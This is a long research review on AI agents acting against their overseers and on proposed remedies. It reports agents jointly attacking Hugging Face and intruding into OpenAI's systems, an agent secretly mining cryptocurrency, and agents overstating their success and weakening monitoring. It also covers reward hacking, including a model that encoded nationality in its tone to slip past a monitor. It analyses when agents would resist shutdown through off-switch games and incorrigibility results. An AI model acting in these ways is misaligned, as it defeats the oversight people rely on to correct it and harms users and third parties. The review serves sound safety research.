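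These cases fit poorly with self-preservation as a general drive, if survival means the continuation of one run. None of the reasons in the table concerns survival or protecting the agent's goals from change. The cases fit better with Bostrom's view that, for software that can copy itself, final goals matter more than the survival of any one copy. They don't show how the same agents would respond to a threat to the model itself, since the model remained intact when a run ended. Some models have resisted deletion or replacement in controlled tests.

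A habit of cooperation may be a simpler explanation than concern for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this training carried over to improvised channels. An agent that has learned to do what other agents ask may volunteer without weighing anyone's chances. Agents did write about helping their peers, but they could have written the same words out of a habit of cooperation.

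### How the behaviour arose

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It also excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

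The investigation also had practical limits. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

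OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. Some of this behaviour had earned reward. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. The overall frequency of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

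This account is plausible, and it agrees with Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever led to it and with Anthropic's experiment in which training on exploitable tasks produced a model that attacked other organisations' computers. But a rise during training does not show which tasks caused it, or whether the attack would have happened without them. A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and treats the problem as mostly mundane.

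Better evidence about causes would require experiments on the models. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asks for outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and test the effect of removing parts of that data. If a model trained without the rewarded cheating no longer joined such attacks, that would support OpenAI's explanation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue more generally in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reports contain too little information to explain what agents did. They give users' prompts as an example of what investigators need.

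The setting mattered as well as the training. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A tendency that training has strengthened may therefore rarely appear in ordinary use, but reappear in a test that omits those instructions.

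### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computing power to earn digital money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes the team's statement that these events "were not triggered by prompts requesting tunneling or mining." According to Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say*, the agent diverted processors meant for its training, and violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time.

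The case looks like resource acquisition, but the published accounts do not describe any plan to spend the money or explain how mining would have helped with the agent's tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and describes mining as a route to a higher reward. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the agent taking processors away from its own training. The agent may have found mining by chance while trying out commands, or repeated something from its training text. The incident shows that an agent diverted resources, but without access to its reasoning, there is not enough evidence to conclude that it did so as a means to a goal.

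### What a count of incidents can establish

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases where agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled even a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

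The list is good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside experiments built to produce it. It cannot show how common the behaviour is, because of how METR assembled it:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of AI systems | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's reports, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. In its own tests, METR saw more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it chose the cases it found most interesting. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

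*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimated how often coding agents misbehave, using 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own use. In 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8 per cent, it seriously overstated its success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete. These figures depend on how the researchers defined and judged misconduct, and people who share their sessions may not be typical users.

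Even the Hugging Face attack, with its hundreds of participants, does not yield a useful rate. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent used the message board, but that figure includes agents that never found the board and so had no opportunity to join the attack. More than 90 per cent of the agents already using the board when the attack began joined it, but these agents had already broken the rules by using the board. Because the participants copied, persuaded and assigned work to one another, their 700 decisions were not independent evidence of what such an agent would do alone.

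## Learning human values instead of fixing a metric

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score, a fixed target that gave them no reason to care what OpenAI wanted from the test. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose instead an agent that aims to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out uncertain what these are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. This approach, known as value learning, is meant to address both concerns. The agent has no fixed metric to push to an extreme, and because it may be wrong about its goal, it has a reason to let people correct it.

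### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the proposal as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. On each turn both see the state of the world, act, and observe what the other did. Later writers usually call this an assistance game.

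The original name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a person's goal by assuming they pursue it efficiently. That method has two flaws. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted their goal would try to get coffee for itself, so it needs the goal of helping the person instead. Second, people who work efficiently are often poor teachers, because they don't stop to show where the spare coffee is.

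In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her θ is 0.52, but the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that expected this would infer that θ was above ½ and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign of balanced preferences, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.04 at first to gain 3.2 later. The teaching and learning don't have to be programmed in, because both the person and the robot benefit from them.

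### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers often do write down a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the agent treat it as a clue to the reward they intended. They assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. If *w* is the stated reward and *w*\* the intended one, then

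P(w | w\*) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, according to *w*\*, of the behaviour that *w* produces in the training setting, and β is how reliably the designer chooses well. The agent works backwards from this formula to estimate *w*\*.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass and forgets that it might meet lava. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't tell from the stated reward whether the designer wants it to avoid lava. Similarly, if the delivery company chose its score while testing the agent on an empty track, adding a penalty for endangering pedestrians would not have changed the agent's behaviour in the tests. The agent should therefore be unsure whether pedestrians matter, instead of concluding that they don't.

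Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent careful. If the agent can learn nothing more, maximising the average reward over all the possibilities is the same as treating that average as the true reward. Suppose crossing lava saves 4 points, but the lava carries a penalty of either 0 or 5 points, with equal probability. Crossing gains 1.5 points on average, so an expected-utility maximiser crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot plan for the worst case among the rewards it considered likely. In this example, the robot would go round the lava, because crossing might lose a point.

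They tested the method on simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, which was absent in training. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even in a harder version where lava had no label and each square was described only by 50 numerical features. All the methods did worse when the designer had defined the reward using a classifier that recognised only the terrain types seen in training.

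This method addresses the decision-theoretic concern, but it has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The agent also cannot infer the intended reward unless something close to it is among the possibilities it considers. And the method treats designers' mistakes as random, whereas real designers may all overlook the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

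### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent would accept the answer to such a question. In the game, a robot can bypass the human's off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but does not know how good the action would be.

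Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A faultless human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

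If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the stakes are equal and the action is more likely to be good than bad, the robot defers only when the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
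|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to the human, and does worse by deferring if the human ever makes a mistake. The original delivery agent, for example, is certain that only parcels count, so it treats each intervention by the dispatcher as a loss.

The original paper uses a more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

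σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is how strongly, on average, the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's decision depends on how good the action is, greater uncertainty makes deferring more attractive. If the human pressed the switch at random, S would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

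The robot should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't just make an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The game addresses the instrumental-convergence concern by changing the value of survival to the agent. But the agent has the most reason to defer when it knows least. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Such an agent would no longer need correcting if it had really learned what people want, but it might have learned the wrong thing.

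### Errors in the agent's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a robot's model of human values contains an error. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the harmful case at +54 instead of −50. With the error, the robot rates the action above the alternative in both cases. It can learn from an order to shut down which case it is in, but not that its values contain a sign error, so it still prefers the action.

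A faulty robot meets the harmful case 5 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot. If the robot had to obey the shutdown order, the human could get an expected value of 0.9, unless the robot found a way to avoid situations where the order could reach it. Carey therefore favours a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that does not rely on uncertainty about values.

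One possible remedy, proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is for the agent to check its own model by obeying every order for a trial period. If the model predicted those orders badly, the agent would keep obeying permanently. Carey replies that this check can also fail. If the agent's software cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one, the agent would think it had predicted the human's orders perfectly, then do harm once the trial ended.

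Carey chose the numbers to show that failure is possible, so they do not indicate how common it would be. The objection is still strong, because people most need an off switch when something else in the system has gone wrong. To be safe from every such error, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which Carey considers computationally impractical.

### Deferring and learning

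An agent with a correct model may still have good reason not to defer. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, and Rob should book without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. This limit is much lower than the 10 per cent in the table, although Rob is again 90 per cent sure that the action is good. It is lower because a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while a good one gains 45.

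People can easily be wrong about their preferences, or misreport them, more than 1.2 per cent of the time. Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after she says no, so Rob loses nothing by listening to her but books anyway.

One reply is that Rob is right to do so, because it is very confident and a bad booking does little harm. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if Rob's prior is sensible, but with a strange prior it could be disastrous. For example, an agent might be so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it permanently turns the sky orange without asking. The off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify people's preferences correctly, and Neth thinks that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. That may be too pessimistic, because a prior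 can cover many possibilities without ranking them exactly, though covering more of them may make the agent less useful.

Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. According to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off, provided it is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating often requires too much computation, and any machine might malfunction. An agent that allows for these possibilities will sometimes have reason to refuse free information. Some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes will too. This is awkward for value learning, because the robot in the lava experiment avoided harm by planning for the worst case. This objection is weaker than the one about wrong answers, since it does not show that agents would refuse information in realistic decisions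 about shutdown.

Another reply is that an agent that nearly always defers may be safe enough. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible and that nobody has given good reasons to expect failures to be rare.

### When the agent knows things people don't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, while her assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

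| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. She then says yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best strategy, the assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

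If the assistant could tell her which code it has, that would solve the problem, because she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to share everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But partial improvements can make the assistant defer less. In some games, allowing it one more possible message changes its best strategy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. In others, giving the human more information reduces deference because the pair can now do better by dividing the decisions differently.

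These strategies maximise the person's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that they can still be a problem because the payoff may not capture everything she wants. For example, if she also cares about being asked, the payoff table is itself an incomplete metric. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, and their game has only one round.

Assistance games become harder when an agent serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who want different things may strategically mislead the agent about their preferences, as voters sometimes do. The paper studies whether people would mislead the agent less if misleading it meant choosing worse options for themselves.

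### Tests at scale

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, most with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house from a plan the assistant cannot see, so the assistant has to infer what to build from the person's actions.

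A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. In the first test, with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

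Real players rated a version of the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant learned from the correction and removed others like them.

This is good evidence that the approach can work with a huge number of possible goals, but it does not answer Carey's or Neth's objections. The training program had the true plan and scored every block against it, so there was no error in the reward. The researchers also didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. They do warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which they tried with the standard algorithm, might give it a reason to stop the person from building.

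Exact solutions remain difficult to find. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives one for problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, but describes the general problem as too slow to solve while the robot is operating. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game and gives efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

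*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents that must decide when to ask a user what they meant. The assistant's internal model of the user differs from the program that plays the user, which makes the test more realistic. Telling a model to ask when unsure may not be enough. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to three models that process images and text. Even in simple tasks, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or turn it into a suitable question.

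### Human feedback and written principles

The most widely used form of value learning is simpler. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses reward models like those that Gao and colleagues tested, trained on people's choices between answers. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where *r* is the reward and *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A's reward is one point higher, people should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The noisy human in the off-switch game follows a formula of the same form. In both models, people's choices are imperfect evidence of what they value.

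An agent in an assistance game remains uncertain about the reward and can keep learning about it, whereas training on feedback usually produces one estimate of the reward and optimises the language model for it. Laidlaw and colleagues add that people can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful answers, and that judging each response separately discourages a model from asking questions that would help only later.

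The learned reward is therefore another proxy metric. Suppose the delivery company asks people to compare shifts using only footage from customers' doorsteps. They will prefer a shift with 11 parcels delivered to one with 8, and the reward model will learn to ignore pedestrians because the raters never saw any. More comparisons of such footage would not help. Like the other proxies Neth describes, a reward model can omit something valuable, weigh values incorrectly or merely correlate with what people want, so optimising hard for it can make answers worse. Marklund and colleagues also treat a reward inferred from people's choices as a proxy for the true reward.

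Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on assistance games instead. The model would talk with a simulated user without being told the user's task, and a second language model that could see the task description would judge whether the model had completed it. The model would earn nothing by fooling the user, but it could still earn reward by fooling the judge. The judge's verdict is therefore a proxy too, though probably a better one than the opinion of a user who can't check the work.

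Developers also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers by those principles, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons used to train a reward model. A principle such as avoiding harm to bystanders can cover situations that no rater has seen, so it could fill the gap left by the doorstep footage. But the principles may conflict or omit something, and the trained model is still optimised for another model's interpretation of them. Inverse reward design suggests that it would be better to treat such a list as evidence of what its writers wanted in the situations they had in mind.

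Human feedback and written principles mainly address the concern about flawed metrics, by replacing a crude metric with a richer one. They can also reduce resistance to shutdown if raters or principles favour answers that accept correction. The model may then comply because training rewarded compliance, whereas the agent in the off-switch game defers because it might be wrong about what people want.

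## Limiting optimisation and building agents that accept shutdown

Value learning is meant to give an agent a better target. Developers can also assume the target will be flawed and limit how hard the agent pursues it, or build the agent so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. Most of these measures help with only part of the problem, and nearly all make the agent less useful.

### Quantilizers

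*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an expected-utility maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduces quantilizers, designed by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the trades people normally make. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, with common actions more likely than rare ones.

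If *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer ignores nine tenths of the distribution, so each remaining action becomes ten times as likely. In general, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If an ordinary trader has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash, this quantilizer has at most a 1 per cent chance, however profitable the crash would be. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

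Best-of-*n* selection has a similar limit, because picking the best of *n* answers makes no answer more than *n* times as likely. This limit offers little protection at the 60,000 answers that Gao and colleagues reached. It also applies to each choice separately, so risk can build up over many choices. A 1 per cent risk per decision can give a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 100 decisions, compared with about 10 per cent for the ordinary trader.

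Quantilizers do little about harmful actions that are already common. Suppose human drivers drive fast in 5 per cent of shifts, and those shifts deliver the most parcels. They all fall in the top tenth, so a delivery quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 drives fast half the time. If only one driver in 10,000 would cut the dispatcher's link, the quantilizer cuts it in at most one shift in 1,000. The method therefore protects against extreme ways of exploiting the metric or seeking control, as long as the trusted distribution rarely includes them.

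*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea on a small grid. Up to four goal tiles were each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent collected about the same displayed reward but much more true reward, though its results varied more. With four goal tiles, an agent that picks at random among the five highest readings finds a real reward four times in five.

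*Embedded Agency* raises the harder problem of where to get a trusted distribution. Treating all possible actions as equally likely would not be safe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilization among its results on retargetable decision-making, the property behind Turner and Tadepalli's extension of the power-seeking theorems. For example, if an agent can reach ten end states, one of which is shutdown, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities picks the state with the highest reward. If rewards are exchangeable, it shuts down one time in ten, the same as a maximiser.

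### Stopping early and changing the proxy

Another approach is to optimise the proxy normally but stop before the true reward falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop. It describes each policy by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The possible policies form a region with flat sides and corners, and the proxy and the true reward are both directions in the same space. Optimisation first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a side of the region, it must turn and follow that side, which may lower the true reward.

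Suppose the designers know that the directions of the proxy and the true reward are at most 30 degrees apart. Optimisation can't move away from the true reward while it stays within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, but beyond that it might. The designers should therefore stop when a step raises the proxy by less than half as much as an equally long step straight in the proxy's direction. For a general angle θ, the threshold is sin θ, which is ½ when θ is 30 degrees.

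Karwowski and colleagues tried this in simulated grids, trees and randomly generated environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if most would still rise. If the designers underestimate the angle, the agent may do as badly as it would have done with no rule at all.

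Developers of language models may be able to find by experiment where to stop optimising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that choose among a model's answers, such as best-of-*n*. As the selection gets stronger, the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Since the true reward changes direction at most once, a developer who can get some careful human evaluation could use it to look for the peak. The paper also proposes hedging, which balances the proxy score against staying close to the original model.

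Neth considers a stopping rule that needs less mathematics: people let the system optimise until things get worse, then switch it off and build a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because harm may be delayed or have another cause. Even a short delay can do a lot of harm. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent that starts at (2, 2) raises true utility from 4 to 6 by the time it reaches (4, 2). If people notice the decline only when happiness reaches 4.2, true utility has already fallen to 4.9, wiping out more than half the gain.

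The rule also depends on the system letting people switch it off, so it fails as a remedy for the decision-theoretic concern if the instrumental-convergence concern is justified. Neth acknowledges this, but thinks making AI systems accept shutdown is arguably easier than building the best proxy for every situation.

Changing the proxy during optimisation can in principle do better than stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility reaches its maximum if Compactness holds and the proxy always covers the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while all other features stay constant. Suppose true utility is x + y + z, the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24, and the agent starts at (4, 2, 2). It first trades x against y, which raises true utility from 8 to 8.64. Trading x against z then raises it to 8.94, and further trades approach the maximum of 9.

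Neth objects that this method assumes people can measure every feature and how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth also rejects simply requiring an AI system to have consistent preferences, since a perfectly consistent system could still kill everyone.

### Combining several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. If three models score one answer 9, 8 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher average but the lower minimum. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using the minimum score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented over-optimisation in its best-of-*n* tests. Using the average did not always prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced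 over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

The main drawback of using several reward models is the computing power they need, which developers can reduce. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three separate scoring layers, which worked about as well as three full models.

An ensemble helps when its members make different errors. If all of them were trained on the doorstep footage, they would all rate a shift of fast driving as excellent. Neth makes the same point about any set of measurable proxies. Ensembles therefore reduce errors from limited or noisy data, but they do not add a value that is missing from the data, and they do not specifically address power seeking.

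### Staying close to known behaviour

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually penalise KL divergence from the original model because they expect the reward model to be most reliable for answers like those it learned from. *Correlated Proxies* supports this reasoning but proposes a different penalty. In one of its simulations, self-driving cars are trained to raise the average speed of traffic. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars instead block the on-ramps, which lets motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

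The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. That can miss a gradual drift, as when a system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin gives slightly less at each step until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. The proposed penalty instead compares how often the agent ends up in each situation and what it does there. It also replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which increases much faster when an agent does something that used to be rare. The agent maximises

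proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where χ² is the divergence, σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the original policy, and *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy. The better the proxy, the weaker the penalty.

Suppose the original policy takes an action once in 1,000 times, and an agent takes it 10 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.37, and √χ² is about 3.1. If the original policy took the action once in a million times instead, the KL divergence would rise to just 1.06, but √χ² would rise to 100.

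The table gives the true reward for four of the paper's five environments. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
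| Chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy alone. The new penalty achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement in the insulin simulation but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation, so staying close to the original policy can mean giving up most of the benefit. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that developers can't do this when they don't know the true reward.

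Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their agents did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward. The researchers also found that agents trained with the earlier method still entered situations the original policy never reached, where a correlation measured under that policy offers no protection. More thorough training of the network that estimates the divergence reduced this. Developers still have to guess the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

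### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose an error of size *t* has probability 1/t². A model can raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before, which adds about 10 to its average score.

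| Size of error | Original probability | New probability | Added score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 10 | about 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 0.00015 |

By exploiting ever larger errors, the model can keep the higher score while its KL divergence falls towards zero. Its answers are no better than before, because it almost always behaves as it did originally. If the errors followed a normal distribution, large ones would be so improbable that the KL penalty for exploiting them would grow with their size. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100, so a penalty based on it would still limit the model. Even heavier tails could make that penalty fail too.

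Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, selecting only the very highest scores gives the same average utility as not selecting at all. A quantilizer with a tiny *q* would therefore also gain nothing.

The problem may not be severe for current reward models. The scores of the two that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for unusual text with extreme scores found only modest scores. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimisation under a weak enough KL penalty can raise true utility without limit. But errors probably aren't independent in practice, and future rewards may have heavier tails. Developers can avoid this particular failure by capping the reward.

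All these penalties mainly address the decision-theoretic concern. They also discourage power seeking if the original policy rarely seeks power, but they can't remove any tendency to seek power that policy already has.

### Approving one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward many steps later, so an agent can learn to take early steps that make later cheating possible. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead.

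If the delivery agent cuts the dispatcher's link, it delivers one fewer parcel now but more later. Ordinary training would reinforce cutting the link because of the later parcels. Under MONA, the agent would get no credit for those parcels, so it would learn to cut the link only if the overseer approved. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The method therefore addresses one source of instrumental subgoals, as well as reward hacking that takes several steps.

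Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on separate tests.

In the second experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The MONA model didn't,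 and it did about as well as possible without that information.

The third was a grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, but the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

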